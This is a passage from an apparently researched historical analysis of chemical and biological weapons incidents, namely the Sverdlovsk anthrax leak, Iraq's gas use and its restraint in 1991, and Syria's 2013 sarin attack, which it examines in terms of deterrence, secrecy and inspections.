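The researchers then looked at weather records from the city's airport. The wind blew along the line of the strip for most of 2 April, and did not do so again before the first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of readings showed wind from that direction. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages south of the city, all on the same line and the farthest 50 kilometres from Compound 19.

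Infected meat could explain only part of this pattern. A bad delivery might have sickened many workers at one site, such as the ceramics factory inside the strip where 18 of the patients worked. But the meat would also have had to miss almost everyone who spent their days elsewhere in the city, and to reach reservists from other districts in the week they came to train. It would also have to be a coincidence that the sick animals lived along the same line, and that the line matched the wind on 2 April. If people had caught anthrax from animals, the animals should have fallen ill well before them, but the first animal deaths with a documented diagnosis came on 5 April, a day after the first human case. Soviet documents mention a sheep slaughtered on 28 March and another that died on 3 April, but the team found no documented diagnosis for either.

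The autopsies also suggested that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. Meselson (1993), in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, reported that lymph nodes in the chest had bled in all 42 cases, but those around the gut in only nine. Most victims did have intestinal bleeding, which may be why the Soviet physicians' autopsy photographs had seemed convincing. The pathologists concluded that the bacteria had usually started in the lungs and reached the gut through the blood.

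Nobody of known age in the team's table was younger than 24, which fit the meat story better than a leak. The Soviet physicians attributed the lack of children to families saving scarce meat for adults doing heavy work, while children ate inspected meat at school. Meselson and colleagues could only suggest that older people might be more susceptible, or that few young people had been in the path of the cloud. This is a real gap, but a small one compared with the evidence from the map, the wind and the autopsies.

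In *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (2016), Sahl, Pearson and colleagues recovered nearly the whole genome of the bacterium from the preserved tissue of two victims. Its closest relatives were two vaccine strains, one of them Russian, and it showed no sign of genetic engineering. This result alone could not have shown where the outbreak began, and Soviet officials might have cited it in their favour, since sick sheep also carry natural strains. But the map had already traced the spores to Compound 19, so the genome shows that a military laboratory may work with an ordinary strain, which makes the absence of engineering poor evidence of innocence.

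### What outsiders knew, and when

American intelligence agencies suspected the right cause long before anyone could prove it. Declassified documents in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) show that in October 1979 the CIA was already weighing émigré rumours of a germ accident, but found the evidence insufficient. After an émigré magazine in Frankfurt printed a fuller account in early 1980, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks, decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and a visit by the Soviet defence minister.

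By March 1980 a committee of the intelligence agencies had concluded that an accident at the military site caused the outbreak. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* (1980) reports that the committee found a "high probability" of an active weapons programme there. The State Department dissented in part, accepting that weapons stocks were involved but seeing too little evidence that the site was still producing them.

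The agencies made many other mistakes. The CIA believed that military forces had handled the outbreak almost alone, but Meselson's team found that they had played little or no part in the medical response. Analysts also thought that inhaled anthrax struck within days, so they attributed the later deaths to contaminated meat, but some victims fell ill weeks after breathing in the spores. The American press also had some doubts. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* presented the "big anthrax scare" as an example of the Carter administration overreacting.

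Meselson was among the doubters. The CIA asked him to examine its evidence, and he distrusted the second-hand reports behind much of it. An American professor who had worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April 1979 had noticed nothing unusual. After Soviet physicians toured the United States in 1988, Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* called their account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. He was mistaken, but he had been trying to visit the city to check. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology* lists a July 1983 proposal to visit and a Soviet refusal in May 1986.

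In 1981 the United States announced that it had evidence of toxin weapons, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia, and it cited both this and the Sverdlovsk outbreak to argue that Moscow was breaking the treaty. Investigators later found the yellow rain charge unsubstantiated. Both accusations came from the same agencies and rested largely on secret evidence, so anyone who doubted one had some reason to doubt the other.

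Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that the American charge was correct. In May he told a Russian newspaper that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Other Russian officials kept denying it. In 1998 a general in the defence ministry suggested that saboteurs had wanted to discredit the institute. He also claimed that nobody at the base, Compound 19, had fallen ill, but the government's compensation list includes five people who lived there.

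### Why did no penalty follow?

The United States asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980, while members of the Biological Weapons Convention were meeting in Geneva to review the treaty. Earle (1980), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, describes briefing leaders of Congress before the reply arrived. Senator Frank Church asked what the government would do if the Soviets denied everything. Earle could say only that officials were giving "general consideration" to further steps.

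That October, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie raised the outbreak again with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In *Message From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*, Muskie reports that he warned the dispute could affect ratification of SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear arms, and asked for talks between experts. Dobrynin replied that they had discussed Sverdlovsk "hundreds of times" and there was no use continuing. Muskie's threat was weak because he reaffirmed in the same conversation that the United States wanted SALT II. Relations were already poor after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so Washington also had less cooperation left to withdraw.

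The treaty offered the United States little help. The CIA's *CBW SIG Issues* (1981), which listed options for senior American officials, recorded six formal protests without a satisfactory answer. It recommended more publicity at the United Nations and a meeting of the treaty's members to strengthen verification. The only remaining remedies were to go to the Security Council, where the Soviets would "certainly veto" any action, or to leave the treaty. Leaving would have done little to punish the Soviets, who were already ignoring the treaty.

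Doubts about the evidence made it harder to rally other governments, but they do not fully explain why the Soviet Union was not penalised. Even after defectors had exposed the programme, London and Washington at first protested only in private.

The programme did lose a production site because of the accident. Yeltsin said that the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, had told the defence minister to scrap it, but that the work moved to another region. According to Wampler and Blanton, Moscow set up a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to fill the gap in anthrax production.

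### How well did the secrecy work?

Washington heard rumours of the leak within six months and made its accusation within a year, although the Soviet Union is often said to have hidden the leak for over a decade. The Soviet government did conceal the proof, and as long as careful scientists could believe its story that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, other governments had a respectable reason not to act. A threat to punish violations is therefore weak if the violator can keep the facts in dispute for years.

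The Soviet government also had advantages in hiding the leak that another government might lack. Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, the state controlled the press, and the disease had a believable natural source. Even so, Russian journalists were openly questioning the official account in 1990, before the Soviet Union collapsed. Proof still depended on luck. Some medical documents had escaped the KGB, local pathologists still had tissue to examine, and a new government wanted to compensate the families. If the old government had survived, the KGB might still be keeping the list of the dead secret.

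### Deaths without an attack

The deaths at Sverdlovsk were accidental. Later accounts from people involved in the programme say that maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. Fear of retaliation might stop a government from ordering an attack, but it doesn't prevent such mistakes, so a state deterred from using its biological weapons can still cause deaths by making them.

Lawful laboratories have accidents too, so the Sverdlovsk leak might have happened without a weapons programme. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, counted 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 caused cases in the wider community and 29 caused deaths. Of the seven they studied closely, only Sverdlovsk involved a weapons site. Experts disagreed about whether the 1979 leak could have come from a site without a weapons programme.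 Meselson's team estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, an amount compatible with defensive research. American weapons specialists insisted that much more had escaped, and Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

Secrecy probably made the accident worse. According to Dhawan and colleagues, senior officers learned of the leak but nobody told city officials. Doctors had to work out for themselves what was killing their patients, and laboratory tests confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, nine days after the release. By then at least 14 of the people in Meselson and colleagues' table had died. Others fell ill as late as mid-May, so a prompt warning might have let doctors give antibiotics to people in the strip before symptoms appeared. It is impossible to say how many lives this would have saved.

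The death toll could have been higher. The wind that day blew away from the city centre, according to an account of experts' views in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. Anthrax also does not spread from person to person, whereas a contagious germ can keep spreading after a leak. H1N1 influenza returned in 1977 and spread around the world. Dhawan and colleagues attribute its return to a laboratory accident, probably during vaccine research.

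### Would it take thirteen years today?

Outsiders had some of the evidence all along. The airport's wind readings were in an American archive, and spy satellites had photographed the area in 1979, though analysts looked closely only after they heard the rumours. Outsiders lacked the names, addresses and movements of the dead. Today, foreigners would probably learn of roadblocks and a run of funerals within days, through commercial satellites and mobile phones. If families could speak freely, researchers might draw much the same map in weeks.

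Genetics would help most in testing a cover story. The Soviet physicians said that bacteria from the bone meal, the meat and the patients all belonged to one strain, but they had relied on simple laboratory tests. Sequencing could check such a claim quickly, provided the suspected government handed over genuine samples. Dhawan and colleagues warn that genetics alone may miss a laboratory origin, and propose also looking for signs such as odd geography, official delay and earlier safety problems. These signs can justify an investigation, but the researchers drew them from leaks they regarded as confirmed, so nobody yet knows how often natural outbreaks show the same signs.

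The 1977 influenza shows that even an obvious clue to an outbreak's origin may not settle the question quickly. The virus closely resembled strains from around 1950, which suggested that someone had kept it in a freezer, yet the laboratory explanation became widely accepted only in 2009–2010. Chinese and Soviet scientists had rejected it, and Western scientists avoided the subject to protect Cold War cooperation. The origin of Covid-19 is still in dispute, despite far better genetic tools.

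Faster detection would also not show whether a leak came from a treaty violation because, as the US Defense Intelligence Agency observed, peaceful and military research on disease look so alike. Even the 1994 study that traced the spores to Compound 19 did not establish what work was under way there. Sensors around the site might have revealed the leak on the day it happened, but outsiders would still have needed inspectors or an insider willing to talk to learn what the laboratory was for.

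## Why did Iraq use chemical weapons on Iran and the Kurds but not on the 1991 coalition?

Iraq's gas attacks of the 1980s, unlike the leak at Sverdlovsk, were deliberate, and foreign governments knew about them at the time. When Iraq fought an American-led coalition in early 1991, it had chemical and biological weapons ready to fire but did not use them. About a week after the fighting stopped, it dropped nerve agent on Iraqi rebels. Saddam Hussein was president from 1979 to 2003, and neither he nor his system of government changed much between 1988 and 1991, so the enemies he faced and what they could do to him probably explain the difference.

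### Gas against Iran and the Kurds

Iraq had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1931, according to UNMOVIC, the UN commission that took over weapons inspections in Iraq in 1999. The Protocol's ban on using gas in war therefore applied to Iraq when it invaded Iran in September 1980. Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but ratified it only in June 1991.

Iraqi officers had worked on chemical weapons since the 1960s without much success. One research institute, which the intelligence services secretly funded, closed in 1978 amid mismanagement and fraud. The programme grew serious when the invasion of Iran failed to bring a quick victory. In June 1981 the defence ministry began work on an industrial scale, according to the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country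 for weapons after the 2003 invasion.

Smithson dates the first attacks to August 1983, when Iraq used tear gas and mustard to stop massed Iranian infantry assaults. In 1984 Iraq became the first country to use a nerve agent on a battlefield. It used tabun first, then sarin and VX. The Iraq Survey Group counted more than 100,000 chemical munitions fired or dropped, nearly all of them in the war with Iran or against Iraq's own Kurds.

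A list the CIA published in October 2002 shows roughly how the attacks grew. It put casualties (dead and injured) at fewer than 100 in August 1983, about 3,000 that autumn, and 8,000 to 10,000 in the fighting for the al-Faw peninsula in February 1986. Estimates of total Iranian casualties run from about 50,000 to more than 100,000. Most survived, many with lasting damage to their lungs and eyes.

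Iraq also used chemical weapons against the Kurds of northern Iraq, some of whom had sided with Iran. On 16 March 1988 Iraqi forces attacked the town of Halabja with mustard and several nerve agents. The Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iraq Used Sarin in 1991* gives about 5,000 deaths and another 10,000 people blinded, maimed or disfigured. Lower counts start at around 3,200, the number of victims whose names researchers had collected by the early 1990s.

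Some accounts blamed Iran for Halabja, partly because there were signs of a cyanide compound and no proof that Iraq had put it into weapons. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* weakens that argument by noting that Iraq had the necessary materials and equipment, and that UN experts had heard Iranian claims of similar Iraqi attacks two years earlier.

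The gas attack on Halabja came during the Anfal, a campaign to destroy Kurdish resistance by emptying the countryside. Human Rights Watch estimated that the Anfal killed between 50,000 and 100,000 people, while Kurdish officials have put the figure as high as 182,000. Firing squads killed most of them. Gas terrified villagers into leaving their homes, after which soldiers rounded them up, so it was more useful to the government than the number of people it poisoned to death suggests.

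### Why nobody stopped it

UN specialists visited Iran in March 1984 and found that mustard and tabun had been used there, but did not name the attacker. After another visit in 1986, they named Iraq. The Security Council's president then issued a statement condemning Iraq's use of gas. In May 1988, two months after Halabja, the Council passed a resolution that condemned chemical attacks in the war and told both sides to refrain from them. The Council imposed no penalty on either occasion.

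The United States knew about Iraq's chemical weapons use independently of the UN. Nelson, in an Iran Times account of declassified American files, reports that Washington knew by 1984 that Iraq had begun using mustard gas the year before. American officials concluded that they had acted too late to stop Iraq from making the weapons and could only slow production. Iraq was also relying on several forms of American support in the war. Few governments wanted revolutionary Iran to win, so most were reluctant to punish Iraq.

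West German businesses also helped to build the programme, supervising construction of Iraq's main chemical weapons complex from East German designs. The Iraq Survey Group called the complex the most modern in the world at the time. Iraq described it as a pesticide plant. According to CSIS, Egypt, which had used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, also helped Iraq.

Iran retaliated, at first without chemical weapons. Its aircraft attacked the complex in the summer of 1985, and it fired a missile at it in October 1986. Iraq moved air defences to the area and carried on. Iran then developed its own chemical weapons. Nelson says Iran used them, in smaller quantities than Iraq did, but other writers dispute this. Iraq's use of chemical weapons kept growing in either case.

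The lack of punishment only partly explains Iraq's use of gas, because gas also worked. The Iraq Survey Group found that it had turned back Iranian assaults when every other method failed, and Saddam credited it with winning the war. Iraq's wartime record doesn't show how much each reason mattered. After the fighting with Iran ended in 1988, governments led by the United States tried to cut off Iraq's supplies. Carus's *Genie Unleashed*, a paper for a Washington think tank, called this response belated and noted that Iraq expanded its programmes anyway.

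Iranian victims later received little justice. When an Iraqi court tried Saddam after his overthrow, prosecutors prepared charges over the Anfal, including Halabja. MERIP's *The Whole Range of Saddam Hussein's War Crimes* (2006) said the court would probably never take up the attacks on Iran because of domestic and international politics.

### What Iraq had ready in January 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The United States assembled a coalition to expel it, began bombing on 17 January 1991 and sent in ground troops on 24 February. By then Iraq had thousands of chemical rockets, shells and bombs, and hundreds of tons of bulk agent. It also had 50 nerve agent warheads for a missile that could reach Israel.

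The biological programme was newer. Smithson traces its revival to Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981, after which Iraqi leaders looked to germ weapons as a strategic alternative, and says success with gas encouraged them further. Foreign suppliers again helped, mostly without knowing it. French and American collections sent bacterial samples, and a British company sold Iraq's health ministry about 40 tons of growth medium for bacteria. Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of military industry, ordered a crash effort in 1990. Just before the coalition's deadline for leaving Kuwait, Iraq filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with anthrax and two toxins, and hid them at air bases, in a canal and in a railway tunnel.

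These weapons would probably have worked badly. UN inspectors later judged that Iraq was years away from being able to spread germs effectively, and the commander of its missile force saw the biological warheads as weapons of terror with little military use. But Saddam did not know how poor the weapons were, so a low opinion of them does not explain his restraint. *New information reveals why Saddam Hussein never used chemical weapons in the Gulf War* (Buch and Sagan, 2013) reports that he told advisers the chemical arsenal was 200 times as powerful as it had been in the war with Iran.

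Iraq fired 43 missiles at Israeli cities during the war, and every one carried an ordinary explosive warhead.

### Did the American warning work?

The best-known explanation is that American threats deterred Saddam. On 9 January 1991, Secretary of State James Baker met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. He brought a letter in which President George H. W. Bush threatened "a terrible price" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Baker added that Americans would demand vengeance for a chemical or biological attack and had the means to exact it, which many took as a hint at nuclear weapons. He also said that after such an attack the coalition would aim to remove Iraq's government.

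Buch and Sagan doubt that the warning made much difference. Aziz refused to take the letter to Saddam, who told interrogators after his capture that he had not known Baker's threats concerned chemical weapons. His testimony is poor evidence by itself, but his actions in 1991 support it. Iraq set Kuwait's oil fields on fire, which the letter had forbidden in the same terms as a chemical attack, so the letter alone cannot explain why Iraq burned the fields but did not use chemical weapons.

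The threat to overthrow Saddam was also weak because Baker had already said it would happen if Iraq stayed in Kuwait, and Iraq was staying. A threat deters only if the punishment depends on what the target does. David Palkki, who helped run an American archive of captured Iraqi records, said at a 2010 meeting that Saddam believed Washington had wanted to topple him since the late 1970s (Washington Institute, *Captured Documents*, 2010). If he did, he would have seen little to gain by sparing the coalition a chemical attack.

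Fear of America's nuclear weapons is harder to dismiss, because Iraqi officials expressed it before Baker said anything. Most of the evidence is in Avey's *Iraq versus the United States* (2019), which draws on captured recordings and documents. In November 1990, two months before Geneva, Aziz told colleagues that using chemical weapons would give the Americans "an excuse for a nuclear attack". Officials studied what a nuclear bomb would do to Baghdad and held a large evacuation drill in one of its suburbs in December. The army spread out its best troops to limit their losses. These measures were not meant to raise morale, since senior figures complained at a December meeting that the civil defence advice was terrifying the public.

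Palkki objects that Iraqi leaders thought a nuclear attack was possible whatever they did. This is true, but Aziz evidently thought that using gas would make one more likely, and that is enough for deterrence. Bush had in fact rejected nuclear retaliation, even for a chemical or biological attack, and a Los Angeles newspaper reported in October 1990 that the military had no plans for it. Iraq's leaders seem to have restrained themselves because of the size of the American arsenal.

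This distinction affects a long-running argument over American policy. According to Sagan (2000), supporters of deliberately vague nuclear threats say the United States needs them because it has given up responding in kind to chemical or biological attacks. The Iraqi records offer some evidence that nuclear weapons deter such attacks, but much less that officials must keep hinting at nuclear retaliation.

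### Weapons for the last stand

In April 1990, fearing an Israeli attack, Saddam threatened to "make fire eat half of Israel" with chemical weapons, but only if Israel struck first, as *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) recounts. That July he told colleagues that his chemical and biological weapons were enough to deter Israel's nuclear ones.

Saddam took a similar position in January 1991. In a recorded meeting a few days after the Geneva talks, he told his commanders to have the germ and chemical warheads ready and named Riyadh, Jeddah and "all the Israeli cities" as targets. When someone asked when they would fire, he said only if Iraq had no choice. Avey quotes another conversation from that month in which Saddam said Iraq would attack Israel with conventional missiles and use the other warheads only in response to similar ones.

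Saddam's orders fitted his plan to keep the gas as a final threat. On 8 January the missile commander was told to use the special warheads only if he got a direct order or if the enemy launched a "massive strike" on Iraq. Saddam told him in person that conventional warheads would come first, and gave a trusted bodyguard a separate radio and telephone network in case that changed. He also arranged for someone else to give the order if he was dead or out of reach. Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that the weapons were meant for retaliation against a nuclear attack on Baghdad. By contrast, Saddam let local commanders decide when to burn the oil fields, which he treated as a battlefield tactic.

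Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, concludes from such records that American and Israeli deterrence played only a small part in protecting Israel. Golov argues that Saddam believed he could hit Israel with these weapons and intended to do so under certain conditions, which never arose. Buch and Sagan largely agree. They cite Saddam's statement to interrogators that Iraq's sovereignty had not been under threat in 1991, and that people would have called him stupid for using the weapons without such a threat.

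This view is closer to Avey's than it looks. Golov shows that Saddam had set conditions for using the weapons, but not why he made them so strict. A leader who expects a gas attack to bring nuclear retaliation has a strong reason to hold off until he has nothing left to lose. If fear of escalation shaped Saddam's conditions, he was deterred, even though no particular warning deterred him. Israel's nuclear weapons, which he often discussed, would have had the same effect.

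Saddam thought that deterrence had worked in his favour too. He and his advisers believed that Iraq's chemical and biological weapons were much of the reason the coalition stopped short of Baghdad after freeing Kuwait. They may have been wrong, since the Bush administration had gone to war to free Kuwait and so had other reasons to stop. But the belief gave Iraq another reason to value the weapons it was about to lose.

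### Was Iraq able to use them?

Practical obstacles probably explain only part of Iraq's restraint. According to a Carnegie Endowment report, Aziz later said that gas would have achieved little against troops with protective equipment, and that American warnings had also mattered. His first reason is plausible for the battlefield, where Iraq had gained most from gas against poorly protected Iranians. It explains less well why Iraq did not use gas on Riyadh and Tel Aviv, where the point would have been terror. Kamil assured Saddam in January that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready, and Iraq's missiles did reach Saudi Arabia and Israel. Palkki therefore rejects technical problems as a full explanation, and thinks that deterrence succeeded for several reasons at once.

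Some evidence suggests that Iraq came closer to using chemical weapons than the recordings imply. Tucker (1997), in *Iraq's Use of CW in Gulf War*, collected wartime press reports that Saddam had authorised front-line commanders to use them once the ground war began. One report came from a British signals officer who had listened to Iraqi radio traffic. Later research cited by Avey concluded that Saddam had probably kept control of battlefield use himself. Iraq also seems to have kept its chemical weapons out of Kuwait, so commanders there would have had none to use.

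Smithson cites a more troubling CIA report, according to which Iraq planned a conventional air raid on Riyadh, followed by a second flight that would spray a biological agent. The coalition shot down the first mission, and Iraq cancelled the second. If this is right, air defences prevented at least one attack, which is deterrence by denial at best. But the report is hard to reconcile with Saddam's repeated statements that he would use such weapons only as a last resort, and Iraq was still testing its spraying equipment when the bombing began. It may have been a contingency plan that someone later described as an order.

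The surviving records are not enough to settle why Iraq held back in 1991. Golov points out that Saddam had told staff not to write down anything about secret weapons, and later appointed a committee to erase what they had written. On the present evidence, Iraq seems to have held back more because it feared US and Israeli retaliation and wanted to keep weapons in reserve for the regime's survival than because of the letter or the condition of the weapons.

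### Sarin near Karbala

In March 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, revolts broke out across much of the country, and Shiite rebels took the southern city of Karbala. Kamil ordered the use of chemical weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's summary of the Iraq Survey Group's findings, he asked for VX, but there was none. His staff then chose sarin over mustard because investigators could detect mustard too easily.

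On 7 March helicopters attacked the rebels near Karbala. One account says they dropped 10 to 20 sarin bombs, another as many as 32. Most of the bombs probably failed to work properly, and a senior weapons official received an angry telephone call. Technicians then filled larger bombs with tear gas, and helicopters dropped up to 200 of those around Karbala and Najaf. Trailers carrying mustard bombs also arrived at the air base, but nobody unloaded them.

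No one knows how many people the sarin killed. The attack was probably too small and ineffective to have killed hundreds, although Kamil cannot have known that the bombs would fail. The Iraq Survey Group's report says in one place that Iraq successfully used chemical weapons to help crush the revolt, but elsewhere it describes bombs that did not go off. An UNMOVIC spokesman suggested that frightening the rebels mattered more than poisoning them.

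American troops were still in southern Iraq at the time. A US intelligence report of 8 March said that Iraq had considered dropping "special ordnance" on another rebel city, Hillah, and that a senior leader, possibly Saddam, might have approved it. Refugees told American soldiers about gas, but the Department of Defense's *Possible Post War Use of Chemical War Agents Against Civilians by Iraq* (2000) explains that few refugees could tell one weapon from another, and that translation added to the confusion. Confirmation came only in 2004, when Iraqi weapons staff described the attack to the Iraq Survey Group. The attack is still easily overlooked. CSIS's account of Syria's 2013 sarin attack, for example, calls the Syrian attack the first chemical attack in the Middle East for 25 years.

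The simplest explanation for why Iraq gassed the rebels a few weeks after sparing the coalition is that the rebels could not threaten Baghdad with nuclear weapons and had no ally that would. This fits the wider pattern of attacks on people who cannot retaliate. Saddam's idea of keeping the weapons for his own survival would also explain it, since the revolt endangered him more than the loss of Kuwait did. The choice of sarin over mustard helps to distinguish the two explanations. A ruler who believed that survival justified anything would have used whatever was available. Kamil's staff wanted an agent that would leave less evidence, which suggests that they still feared what the coalition would do if it found out, and that this fear influenced how they attacked Karbala but did not stop them.

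### Disarmament by inspectors and sanctions

The ceasefire terms went much further than any arms treaty. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would check the chemical, biological and missile work, and the International Atomic Energy Agency would deal with the nuclear programme. Economic sanctions would stay until Iraq complied, and a breach could mean renewed war. This put immense pressure on Iraq, which had imported about 70 per cent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals before the war. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) notes that bombing had done more damage than American officials had expected or admitted, and had contributed to an acute humanitarian crisis.

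Saddam first tried to deceive inspectors with false declarations, and Kamil advised him to admit only what foreigners already knew. In mid-1991, Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons, along with many of the records. Officials hoped this would make their false declarations true and end inspections quickly, but it left them unable to prove what they had done. Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025), a study of the captured records, describes the years that followed as a cycle in which Iraq denied a programme until inspectors produced evidence, then admitted only the part they had evidence for.

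The biological programme stayed hidden longest. According to Smithson, scientists had to sign a document accepting execution if they revealed it, and its main factory switched to making a pesticide as cover. UNSCOM's inspectors suspected from their first visit that Iraq was lying. By July 1995 they had gathered enough evidence to make Iraq admit producing biological agents, though it still denied putting them in weapons.

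In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors and American intelligence officers. Iraq hurried to confess before he could expose it. Officials tried to shift the blame to him by filling a henhouse on his farm with documents, films and equipment and hinting that inspectors should look there. Kamil returned to Iraq in February 1996 and was killed. Inspectors had the biological factory destroyed that year.

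A CIA review in 2004 concluded that Iraq's major efforts at concealment had ended in 1995, and that handing over the documents in the henhouse was a real attempt to come clean while saving face. At the time, however, it made foreign analysts more suspicious. Kamil had revealed weapons that the UN had not suspected, and the analysts concluded that a government that had hidden so much must be hiding more.

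Pauly argues that Iraq stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors because it saw no reward for cooperating. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The following year Congress made the removal of Saddam official American policy. Saddam told advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He ended cooperation in August 1998, the inspectors left in December, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. The same problem had weakened Baker's warning in 1991, because a target that sees punishment as certain whatever it does has less reason to obey.

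### The mistake of 2003

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, partly because they believed it still had chemical and biological weapons and was making more. The Iraq Survey Group found no such arsenal. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible sign that Iraq had made chemical munitions since.

The belief was mistaken, but there were reasons for it. Iraq had used these weapons, lied about them for years and destroyed them without witnesses, and its accounts still had gaps. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Chemical Weapons Program Profile* mentions about 550 mustard-filled shells that Iraq said it had misplaced after the 1991 war. Analysts took such gaps as evidence of hidden stocks, but many resulted from bad records and a clumsy cover-up. Inspectors had also been out of the country for four years. When they returned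 in late 2002, Iraqi officials made what the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, called an "almost frantic" effort to find evidence for the inspectors. By then President Bush's son, George W. Bush, had told an interviewer that Saddam had to go.

The CIA had made the opposite mistake in 1969, when it underestimated the Soviet programme. In both cases, analysts who lacked evidence relied on their general view of the government. In Iraq's case, they saw Saddam Hussein as a habitual liar who would never give up his weapons. Neither mistake was a wild guess, so more scepticism in one direction would not have prevented both.

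Old chemical munitions did turn up after the invasion. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center reported that coalition forces had recovered at least 501 since May 2004, many of them rocket warheads containing sarin. All dated from before the 1991 war, so they show that Iraq's disarmament was incomplete but not that the programme had survived.

There is less agreement about what Saddam would have done later. The CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), another part of the Iraq Survey Group's report, concluded that he wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons. It estimated that Iraq could have made large quantities of mustard within three to six months. Pauly puts more weight on Saddam's wish to escape sanctions and thinks he soon gave up preserving the programmes. Both accounts could be true if Saddam was waiting to see whether the pressure would lift.

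Saddam said he had kept the weapons in 1991 in case a foreign army marched on Baghdad to remove him, which first happened in 2003. His son Uday, who ran a militia, reportedly tried to obtain chemical weapons for the fight, but the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that any were available to him.

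## Did threats, strikes and inspections stop chemical attacks in Syria?

Bashar al-Assad's government gassed rebel-held towns during Syria's civil war of 2011 to 2024. The United States threatened it with force over chemical weapons, which nobody had done to Iraq over its gas attacks in the 1980s, and later helped to disarm Syria and bombed it twice. The war therefore offers several tests of deterrence on one ruler. *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons* (Quillen, 2026) reviews a 2025 book of the same name, in which Matthew Moran, Wyn Bowen and Jeffrey Knopf find that deterrence largely failed up to August 2013, that pressure to disarm largely succeeded that autumn, and that deterrence then failed again.

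### The red line

In July 2012, more than a year into the uprising, a Syrian foreign ministry spokesman said the country would use its chemical weapons only against foreign attackers, never on Syrians. On 20 August President Barack Obama said moving or using "a whole bunch" of them would cross a red line and change his calculations. He did not say how much use would cross the line or how the United States would respond.

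Small attacks began within months. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, dates the first to 23 December 2012, in Homs. In June 2013 the White House said that Syrian forces had used sarin several times and killed perhaps 100 to 150 people. In response, it promised the rebels more aid. By August the government had carried out about a dozen attacks without provoking an American strike.

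These attacks may have been small because Assad took the warning seriously and was testing it, or only because local commanders wanted to clear particular streets. Either way, Assad learned that small attacks had few consequences for him.

### The sarin attack on Ghouta

Before dawn on 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a belt of rebel-held suburbs and farmland around Damascus. UN inspectors had arrived in the capital three days earlier to investigate older allegations of chemical attacks.

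Estimates of the death toll range from under 300 to more than 1,400. French intelligence counted at least 281 deaths from videos, and British intelligence estimated 350 or more. Hospitals supported by Médecins Sans Frontières reported 355 deaths among their own patients. The Syrian Network for Human Rights counted more than 1,100, and the US government put the toll at 1,429. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) gives roughly 1,400. The low numbers were minimums based on partial evidence, so they do not really contradict the high ones. This was the deadliest chemical attack since Halabja by every count except perhaps the lowest.

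The UN team confirmed that sarin had been used by testing blood samples, soil and rocket fragments. Its mandate did not let it name the attacker, but it published the types of rocket and the direction they had come from. The Arms Control Association's *Seizing Control of Assad's Chemical Arsenal* (2013) concluded that the findings pointed to Assad's forces "beyond reasonable doubt".

Assad denied responsibility, and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, wrote in the *New York Times* that rebels had probably carried out the attack to provoke US intervention. This had some plausibility because it seemed reckless for the government to use sarin a short drive from UN inspectors. But a separate UN commission found the following year that the attackers had probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile.

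Moran, Bowen and Knopf think that Assad risked an American air strike because he feared a rebel advance on Damascus more. If so, a more believable threat could still have failed. They conclude that Washington should have threatened Assad's hold on power, which he cared about most. But Obama did not want another war in the Middle East, and Quillen adds that American officials feared Islamic extremists would take over if Assad fell. Assad may also have doubted the threat, because the United States had left several earlier attacks unpunished, so the case cannot show that the threat's credibility was irrelevant.

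### The threat of force and the Russian deal

On 31 August Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress. Two days earlier Britain's House of Commons had voted against joining in, and Congress looked likely to refuse too. On 9 September Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by giving up all his chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea within hours, and Syria accepted it.

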